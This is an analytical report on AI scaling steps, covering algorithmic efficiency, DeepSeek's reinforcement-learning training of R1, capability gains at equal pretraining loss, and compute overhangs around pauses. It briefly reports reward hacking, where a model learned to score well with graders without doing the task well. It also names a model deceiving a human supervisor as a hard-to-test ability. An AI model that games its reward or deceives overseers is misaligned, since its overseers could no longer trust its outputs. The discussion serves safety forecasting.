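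The average rate of improvement matters for staged scaling even without an unusual discovery. Suppose six months pass between a company's last tested model and its next one. If its methods improve at 3× a year, they improve by about 1.7× in that time; at 10× a year, they improve by about 3.2×. A planned doubling of compute then becomes a 3.5× or 6.3× increase in effective compute. The company can allow for this by using less compute. A single large advance is harder to allow for because it adds to the average improvement and nobody knows when it will happen.

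### Who can find the next advance

A company might see a large advance coming if only a few laboratories had the resources to make one. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and, where possible, how much computing hardware the researchers had.

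Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. Nine took almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation or of spreading it over many chips, which could be checked without training a whole model. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

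The amount of compute used to develop an innovation also didn't reliably predict its value. According to the list in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla experiments, which corrected a mistake, took about 2,600 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues value that correction at 3.7× and the Transformer at 352×. University researchers produced seven of the 36 innovations on the list, including FlashAttention and AdamW, a widely used method for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

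Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, early explorations and later work to confirm that an idea works in larger models. The list also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by about 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. That would be too much for most universities, but 10 to 100 times less than companies used to train their largest models in 2025.

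Josephson instead concludes from similar history that the most valuable advances show their worth only at large scale, which gives companies with a lot of compute a major advantage in finding them. The two views are compatible if having an idea is treated as separate from learning how much it helps. Eight chips were enough to show that the Transformer worked, but it took much larger runs to show how far its advantage would grow. The next large advance could therefore come from almost anywhere, including a public paper, but only a few companies could find out its full size, and they may do so by using it in their largest run.

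Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small trials but disappoint at large scale. A company that treated every promising trial as a warning of a large jump would therefore have many false alarms.

### The case for smooth progress

Christiano made the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying, someone will probably finish the worse version first, and it will be almost as useful. As Astral Codex Ten summarises the argument, transformative inventions should rarely appear without meaningful precursors. Even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve on a graph of British economic output.

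The AI Impacts data give some support to Christiano's argument that large jumps are less likely in what customers want, because competitors work hardest on it. The researchers separated measures of product performance, which are close to a technology's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can process in a day, from measures of single features, such as the size of a ship. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features had a jump of at least a century, compared with none of the six trends in product performance, though six is a small sample.

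The same should apply to new training methods. Researchers first try an idea in a small model, where it often works badly. If it shows promise, they improve it and give it more compute, so several weaker versions come before the one that produces the best model in the world. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who expects gradual progress, adds that a smaller trial first would add little to the cost. A company planning to increase compute 10,000-fold could try a hundredfold increase first for about 1 percent more.

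One reply to Shah was that a new method may look hardly better than the old one on small datasets but do far better with much more compute. Safeguards designed for the old method may not work with the new one, or the company may not bother to rebuild them. Shah answered that a company that noticed dangerous behaviour partway through would switch the system off and fix the problem, because it would have learned to do so from earlier, less serious failures. That requires intermediate models to exist, the company to test them, and the dangerous behaviour to show up in those tests.

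### The case for sudden leaps

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the ideas must have anything like 95 percent of the effect. His example is the first nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor sets off the next. If 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,001, it grows. An hour before its reaction became self-sustaining, the first reactor was almost the same machine, but it produced hardly any power.

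In AI, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. It added only a little new technology to what already existed, but it broke the trend in playing strength. He makes a similar argument about humans and chimpanzees, whose achievements differ far more than their brains do. On this view, adding a missing piece late can make many existing pieces useful at once.

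Gradualists have answers to both examples. DeepMind put far more engineering effort into AlphaGo than anyone had put into a Go program before, so its success may show what happens when a well-funded team enters a neglected field. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every model useful. These answers are convincing for language models built by familiar methods, because several rich companies are already looking for every improvement. They are less convincing for a new approach that, like Go before AlphaGo, has had little work put into it.

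Much of this dispute is about the whole industry or the whole economy, but staged scaling depends on the steps of one company, which can look very different. Imagine five companies, each of which makes its methods 10× as efficient in a single leap every two and a half years. They take turns, so every six months the company in last place moves to the front, with methods about 1.6× as efficient as the previous leader's. A graph of the best methods in the industry would show steady growth of about 2.5× a year, in small steps, even though every company was making tenfold leaps.

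In this example, the experience of a company that makes such a jump would come from a model trained with methods a tenth as efficient as its new ones. The company could still learn from rivals that already had models nearly as efficient as its new one, but it would need to know what their tests had found and whether their safeguards would work on a model built differently.

### DeepSeek-V3's training cost

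DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1. Josephson reports that the final training run of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. That is about 11 times as many chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the V3 run would have cost about $5.6 million.

The cost of one training run is much less than the cost of developing the model, which also includes salaries, any chips the company bought, and the experiments that led to the final design. Barnett estimates that the published experiments behind DeepSeek's own five innovations in V3 took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, some 13,000 times as much as those in the original Transformer paper. The estimate for V3 excludes failed experiments. Comparing the cost of one run with another company's whole research budget would make the efficiency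 gain look far larger than it was.

The 11× difference in chip-hours is a fairer comparison because both figures are for a final run, but not all of it is compute-equivalent gain. V3's training used less precise numbers for some of its arithmetic, which makes each operation faster but does not reduce the number of operations needed. Much of the rest probably came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which was already well known but which Llama 3.1 did not use. The gap therefore reflects Meta's choices as well as DeepSeek's discoveries, and companies that keep their methods secret may already have been as efficient as DeepSeek.

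V3 fits the gradualist account well when seen from inside DeepSeek. The company published its version of mixture-of-experts in January 2024, a way to reduce the memory used by attention in May, and a better way to share work among the experts in August. V3 also largely builds on DeepSeek-V2, which the company had already trained. Anyone who read these papers closely had months of warning that DeepSeek's next model would be efficient.

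Relying on an industry average would have given much less warning. Over five months, progress of 3× a year predicts a gain of about 1.6×, and progress of 10× a year predicts about 2.6×. Both are well short of 11×, even if part of that difference came from faster arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's later success in approaching OpenAI's o1 within months is less mysterious if software improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of stronger models.

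DeepSeek's papers could also have led to a large step at another company. Suppose a developer that had trained its last model the way Meta trained Llama 3.1 then adopted all of DeepSeek's methods at once and doubled its compute. If the full 11× carried over, its next model would be a step of 22×, or about four and a half doublings. The developer would not have discovered anything itself, and it could have measured most of the gain beforehand by training a few mid-sized models with the new methods.

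## Reinforcement learning for reasoning on an unchanged base model

DeepSeek got a much larger improvement out of V3 without pretraining it again. In January 2025, a month after releasing V3, it presented models made by training the same base model with reinforcement learning for reasoning. One of them, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a hard mathematics exam during this training. The method costs far less than pretraining a bigger model, and a company that measured its scaling steps only by pretraining loss would not have counted it as a step.

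### How the training works

A language model can answer a question straight away or write out its working first. Researchers call the working a chain of thought. Every token of it gives the model another round of calculation before it settles on an answer. Base models can reason this way if someone asks them to think step by step, but they do it unreliably. Reinforcement learning makes them better at it:

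1. Give the model a question whose answer a program can check.
2. Have the model write many separate attempts, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
3. Check the answers and give each attempt a reward.
4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the attempts that beat the average for that question, and less likely to produce the others.
5. Repeat with new questions, using the adjusted model.

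Reinforcement learning can train a model to solve problems without the human-written solutions that earlier methods relied on. Those solutions are expensive to collect and may limit the model to human ways of reasoning.

DeepSeek's version of the fourth step gives each attempt an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

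Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The full method also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalises it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

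### DeepSeek's recipe and results

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero was not trained on human solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its questions came from mathematics, coding and logic. One reward was for correctness. To check this, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

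At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. The mathematics exam was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. R1-Zero scored well above the average human competitor.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer throughout training, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Scores and answer lengths also jumped after 8,200 steps because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Epoch AI puts the AIME score at 71 percent after 8,000 steps, so some of the last seven points probably came from the higher limit.

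Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. Total training compute therefore rose by a factor of about 1.2, or about a quarter of a doubling.

R1-Zero was awkward to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and alternated between two kinds of training. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Next it had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and trained on those together with other material, about 800,000 samples in all according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each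 stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | After reinforcement learning for reasoning | After training on selected answers | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
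| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero had almost all of the improvement in mathematics before DeepSeek had anything like a product, and it was better at science than the finished model. The later stages mainly improved programming and usefulness to ordinary users. A company that waited for the finished version before testing would have had an untested model with most of the jump in mathematical and scientific ability for some time.

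The gains were uneven. R1 was not much better than the ordinary version of V3 at software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Writing has no reliable automatic check. A second model can grade the work, but the model in training may learn to score well without doing the task well, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek found that using graders based on human preferences for too long could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final round.

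After a jump of this kind, other developers could gain some of the new ability without repeating the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on reasoning that R1 generated, and they outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models.

### Large gains at the same pretraining loss

The clearest evidence that the leading American companies had similar jumps is in Kaplan's figures, which pair each model's pretraining loss with the finished model's AECI score. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets them out:

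| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI's losses are not comparable with Anthropic's.)

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, accounted for 15.5 of the 22 points gained between GPT-4o and o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended thinking mode, accounted for 7.6 of Anthropic's 10.5 points. Each company's largest rise came when it first adopted the new kind of training, which is when its experience with earlier models would have been least useful.

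GPT-4.5 scored below even o1, despite its better base model. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A company that has pretrained a strong base model can be fairly confident of getting a useful model out of it, but it cannot tell from the loss how much more ability the next training stage will add.

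Measuring the loss while the model reasons would apparently not help. Pachocki says chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This makes sense because predicting someone else's text is a different task from working at length on a proof.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart. It infers that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. This comparison is less reliable than the one between GPT-4o and o1 because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this.

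Equal losses also don't prove that two models share a base. GPT-4o is only Epoch AI's best guess for o1's base model, and o3's slightly lower loss suggests that it had a slightly different base. The AECI scores also include every other improvement made after pretraining, such as better examples and tools. Still, DeepSeek started from a known base model, added almost nothing except reinforcement learning, and got the same kind of rise. Reinforcement learning was therefore probably responsible for much of OpenAI's gain too.

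### Improvement among open-weight models

Kaplan compared seven models, chosen to make a point about loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates more generally how much models improve at the same loss, using 19 reasoning models whose base models anyone can download. These reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

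Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text that appeared after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. A linear regression then predicted each finished model's score on the public ECI from two things:

ECI score = constant + a × base model's loss + b × release date

The coefficient b, the improvement that better base models do not explain, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two of these models had equally good base models but came out a year apart, the later one would typically score about seven points higher. The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

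The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half the pace of progress would remain if base models stopped improving and everything else continued as before.

Ivanov got about the same result whether the test text was web pages, code or a mixture of other material. This weakens one objection to OpenAI's loss figures, that testing on code exaggerates recent progress because companies now train more on code. Restricting the analysis to a single developer changed the estimate more, but the change was within the margin of error.

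Ivanov is not sure how well the result applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT. It may apply less well because developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models. Part of their yearly gain may come from this, and the leading companies have no stronger model to copy. But the leading companies have more compute for reinforcement learning, and if a limit on loss made later training the only way to advance, they would put more effort into it than any developer in the sample had reason to.

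All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the study measures how fast the method kept improving after developers adopted it and leaves out the initial jump. At 6.9 points a year, a company that tested a new model every six months would see scores rise by about 3.5 points each time from this source, and it could plan for that. The rise from GPT-4o to o1 was more than four times as large, though the two indexes are not on exactly the same scale.

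### Longer thinking as a second multiplier

Reinforcement learning for reasoning also lets a developer buy more ability each time someone uses the model. Training compute does not record this spending.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, each token takes about 74 billion operations. A 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP, and an answer with 32,000 tokens of reasoning takes 64 times as much. Even the long answer takes less than a billionth of the compute used to pretrain V3, so a company can have the model reason far longer on a few important problems.

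The simplest way to use more compute is to ask the same question several times. When Guo and colleagues took R1-Zero's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem, its AIME score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. This cut the share of wrong answers by 40 percent without further training.

The earlier formula for the size of a step leaves this out. It can be added as a third factor, T, the compute-equivalent gain from thinking longer:

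step = (C₂ × G₂ × T₂) / (C₁ × G₁ × T₁)

In the earlier example, doubling the compute (C = 2) and using a method 5× as efficient (G = 5) made a step of 10×. If the company also lets the new model think for long enough to add a gain of 4× (T = 4), the step becomes 40×, or more than five doublings. These figures are invented. A company can change T after training has finished, so a model that passed its tests with a short thinking limit might be considerably more capable a week later, when an engineer raises the limit.

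The second and third factors are hard to measure separately. R1-Zero learned to reason better and to reason for longer in the same training run, and each would have helped less without the other. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of o1 set to think at length, the score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a standard mathematics test. Those gains combine better training with more thinking, so multiplying a separate figure for each could count the same improvement twice.

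Scores can also depend on how much thinking the tester allows. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with publicly available ones. That doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's models much, but it makes comparisons between the companies unreliable. Tools can make comparisons unreliable too, because o3 scores much higher with them than without, with no additional training compute.

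A company pays for training once but pays for thinking with every answer, so long thinking times may be practical for only a few copies of the model. An AI company can spend more on its own research problems than most customers would pay, so the most capable version of a model may be the one its developer uses internally.

### Estimating the compute-equivalent gain

Comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much extra pretraining would have matched the jump from GPT-4o to o1. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o after a tenfold increase in pretraining scale. o1 gained more than that with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o is a fair starting point for the tenfold increase, o1's compute-equivalent gain was more than 10×.

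A bolder estimate assumes that every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds ten points. On that assumption, o1's rise of 15.5 points is equivalent to about 35× more pretraining compute, and o3's rise of 22 points to about 160×. These figures rest on a single pair of models and include the effect of longer thinking. GPT-4.5 might also have scored higher with better post-training, which would make each tenfold increase worth more and the gain from reasoning smaller. But even a gain equivalent to 10× more pretraining compute is large compared with the compute used for reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

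The gain also varies greatly by subject. It was very large in competition mathematics and small for R1 in software engineering. Some problems may be unsolvable without reasoning, however much a model is pretrained, and for those the gain has no finite value. A company trying to predict its next scaling step would have to forecast each ability it was worried about separately, since an average could hide a very large jump in one of them.

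### New abilities or latent ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes a model use ones it already had. If the base model already had the abilities, it limits how large the jump can be, and a developer might estimate that limit before training. The base model is a much poorer guide to the size of the jump if training creates the abilities.

Guo and colleagues mostly favour the explanation that the ability was already latent in the base model. They write that base models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute will bring it out. V3's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many examples of careful reasoning, and could already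 produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

The method's arithmetic supports this view. An attempt has to succeed before training can reinforce it. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, it has an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6 percent, and the model will usually learn nothing from that problem. The rewards also contain little information. Each reward shows only whether an answer was right, which is at most one bit, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied less than a megabyte, while V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is hard to see how the model could have learned much new mathematics from the rewards alone.

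But a model can gain a lot of new ability from little outside information. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became far stronger than any human, using only the rules of Go and the results of games against itself. A language model may improve in a similar way. Once it reliably solves easy problems, it will sometimes solve harder ones that it could not solve before, and training can then reinforce those successes. After enough rounds, it may solve problems that the original base model would not have solved in a million attempts. The distinction between creating this ability and drawing it out is then partly a matter of wording.

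Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer could give the base model many attempts at each problem to get some indication of what the training might achieve. If the model solves a problem even occasionally, training could plausibly make that ability dependable, so the developer should prepare for that in advance. Failure on every attempt is weaker evidence of safety, since the model may still learn to solve the problem through intermediate successes. The test also needs tasks with checkable answers, and many of the abilities that matter most for safety, such as deceiving a human supervisor over several weeks, are hard to test even once.

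### How the returns change with more training

The first reasoning models took little extra compute to improve because companies had used so little for reinforcement learning. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.1, the total is 1.1 units. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total to 2 units, which is less than a doubling. A second tenfold increase raises it to 11 units. At that point, further progress takes about as much compute as scaling up pretraining does.

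Companies were quickly moving past the stage at which reasoning training could be scaled up with little compute. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. From o1 to o3, the AECI score rose by 6.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the first step. The smaller gain may reflect diminishing returns, but two steps are too few to establish a trend, and o3 also benefited from better methods.

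A company that knew its position on an S-shaped curve like those of Khatri and colleagues could predict the result of its next step fairly well. But better methods can raise the curve's ceiling, and harder questions and better base models may raise it too. Companies also need far more tasks than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, where a model can attempt tasks and receive rewards.

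Ivanov's models kept improving at a given loss until at least July 2026, a year and a half after R1, so the method was still producing gains then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that faster growth in its index roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, although *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports no such change in Anthropic's models until late 2025. If companies reached the period of rapid gains at different times, one developer's steady returns would have been a poor guide to another's next results.

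## How unused potential builds up when scaling waits

Reasoning models improved so quickly partly because companies had done so little reinforcement learning before them. Fairly cheap training drew on ability that the base models had probably had for some time. Researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang. It builds up while a company waits to scale, whatever the reason, and the company can then use it all in one step. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives an example from another field, the World Wide Web, which spread so quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

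### Four kinds of overhang

The most obvious kind of unused potential is computing power that a company has not yet put into a single training run. It builds up when the company's supply of chips grows faster than its largest run. Few of these chips need to sit idle in the meantime. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on research into more capable models and 19 percent on serving customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. To use this potential, the company moves chips from their other work, along with any new ones, to one large run.

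Research ideas build up in a similar way. Between large runs, researchers keep finding better methods and testing them in small trials. The next large run then combines the methods that worked. A company can't be sure of their combined effect, because some gains grow with scale and others overlap. Published papers add to every company's stock of ideas, even if the company has discovered nothing itself.

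A finished model can also have latent ability, meaning things it could do with better instructions, tools or further training but does not yet do reliably. This overhang grows when a company trains a stronger base model without learning to make full use of it. Some extra training, or just a better prompt, may be enough to bring out this ability.

Finally, a company may have enough computing power to run many copies of a model as soon as it finishes training one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in this sense. Training a model takes roughly three times as many operations per token as having it write. The compute that pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore let it write about 44 trillion. At 50 tokens a second, some 28,000 copies running nonstop would take a year to write that much. The real number of copies would be lower, because chips usually work less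 efficiently during writing than during training. Even so, a company that has tested one copy may know little about what thousands could do together.

A chip can't train a model and run copies of it at the same time, but once a large training run ends, the chips that trained the new model are free to run it.

### What developers can add to a finished model

The main early study of latent ability, by Davidson and colleagues in 2023, predates reasoning models. It covered five groups of techniques: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most of the gains were equivalent to using more than 5× the training compute, and many to using more than 20×. Adding a technique typically took a one-time amount of compute below 1 percent of that used for the original training, though some techniques also greatly increased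 the compute needed for every answer.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to work step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26× in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Training that second model on human checks of each step | A further 8× or so in mathematics | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
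| LATS, a program that has the model search through and review many attempts | Over 10× in coding | None | About 80× |
| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved | Over 22× in coding | About 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5× in science, over 67× in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher on a coding benchmark than GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples, although training GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute. Anyone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made this improvement. Davidson and colleagues saw this as a problem for regulators, because many people could improve a leading model that only a few companies could afford to train.

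The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' results. Their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000× on a mathematics benchmark for one combination of techniques, and they warn that some of these estimates look implausibly high. Most of the gains were also narrow, while extra pretraining tends to help with almost everything. The team did not know how gains would combine or change as models grew, but noted that many techniques work only in sufficiently large models. If so, a company that scales up its base model may also be adding to the model's unused potential.

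The study recommended that developers leave a "safety buffer" by turning on protective measures at an ability level below the one they consider dangerous, to allow for future improvements. A buffer sized for a 5× gain would be too small if the gain turned out to be 20×.

Later results support the main finding and suggest that the gains can be broader than in the 2023 examples. On an index of many benchmarks, the move from GPT-4o to o1 was worth more than a tenfold increase in pretraining. Ivanov's estimate of about seven index points a year at equal pretraining loss suggests that developers kept finding more unused potential after that first jump. These gains took little compute at first, but companies soon began to use far more for reinforcement learning. Current models already include some of the 2023 gains. Reasoning models work step by step by default, so asking them to do so probably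 adds little. Other techniques still help, such as taking the most common of several answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

### An 18-month wait

Chips and ideas multiply each other in the next large run. If a company's methods become 3× as efficient each year, and the compute it could put into one run grows 2.5× a year, the unused step after t years is:

stored step = (3 × 2.5)^t

After 18 months without a large run, the methods are about 5.2× as efficient and the available compute is about 4× as large, so the next run would be a combined step of about 20×, or 4.4 doublings. With a new run every six months, the same progress would be split into three steps of about 2.7× each. The final model would be equally strong, but the company would have had two intermediate models to study.

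The size of the stored step depends heavily on what continues during the wait. If research stops but chips keep arriving, the step is only 4×. If research continues without new chips, it is 5.2×. If both continue and methods improve at 10× a year, as in one of the higher recent estimates, it is about 125×. A short wait stores little. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks in Anthropic's pretraining of its next model. At the original rates, a six-week delay would store about 1.3×.

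These figures exclude latent ability and the number of copies. After 18 months, the company could run about four times as many copies of a model of a given size. If its engineers have meanwhile learned to get better results from the old model, the same techniques may make the new one stronger than expected from its effective compute.

A company can build up a backlog without any pause. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that its pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, it may have built up a backlog this way.

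### The case for moving early

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman made an early version of the argument against waiting in a talk that Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They asked whether hardware or software would hold back the first AI as capable as a person. If hardware was the limit, the first such AI would need about the largest computer its developers could afford. They would have little computing power left to run more copies, and further progress would have to wait for better hardware. If software was the limit, computers would keep improving while researchers looked for the missing idea. Once they found it, they could immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. The transition would therefore be fairly gradual if this AI arrived early, but sudden if it arrived late.

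Nick Bostrom developed the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a project might scale up a human-level AI by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. Bostrom also expected that such an AI could improve rapidly by reading the whole internet.

Members of the reading group asked why developers would have left such easy gains unused. They argued that an AI that could read so fast should have read most of the internet before it reached human level. They were largely right, because language models learned from vast amounts of web text while still far less capable than people. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar objection about hardware: the developers of a promising AI would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get, since using less would mean giving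 up profit. The objection is strong when developers are free to use what they have, but much weaker when a law or an agreement prevents them.

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea to argue for developing AI sooner. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. A passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* adds that the safest course is for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Altman thought an early arrival was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

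One commenter in that discussion was puzzled, because companies in 2023 could still increase their training compute a great deal, so even an immediate breakthrough would come with a large overhang already in place. The commenter suggested distinguishing ten years of steady research that ends in success from a ten-year stop followed by almost immediate success. Only the stop necessarily leaves ten years of new chips unused, so Altman's argument is a better reason to avoid a long stop followed by a rush than to hurry in general.

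The argument also assumes that OpenAI could not influence the supply of chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* criticises Altman for trying to expand that supply. In the comments on a copy posted on another site, *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety*, its author later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. This casts doubt on how much weight Altman gave the argument, but doesn't show that the argument is wrong. OpenAI's 2023 post also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Unless chip production also slowed, such a limit would itself create an overhang.

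### Whether a pause makes the later jump worse

The argument against a pause follows from the 18-month example. If governments or companies stopped large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, competition would push each developer to use all of those improvements at once when the pause ended. Safety researchers would then face a model 20× beyond anything they had studied, and society would have had no practice with the models in between.

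*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears from the claim that it makes a pause harmful overall. People often confuse the two, but the first is much easier to support. The second is true only if the harm from a faster catch-up outweighs the benefit of the delay, so its supporters need to explain how large the overhang would be and why developers would use it all at once.

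#### Pauses in other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a clear trend paused because of some outside cause, then growth rapidly returned to the trend because an important input had improved in the meantime. None fully fit this pattern.

The closest example was the land speed record. It made no significant progress between 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite reach its old trend before stalling again.

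Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Some restrictions usually remain after a ban ends. For example, biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban. The money might return quickly, but the workers would take longer. Demand for the technology's inputs may fall too. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for some specialised chips, so stopping AI development would probably slow progress in chips. Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace.

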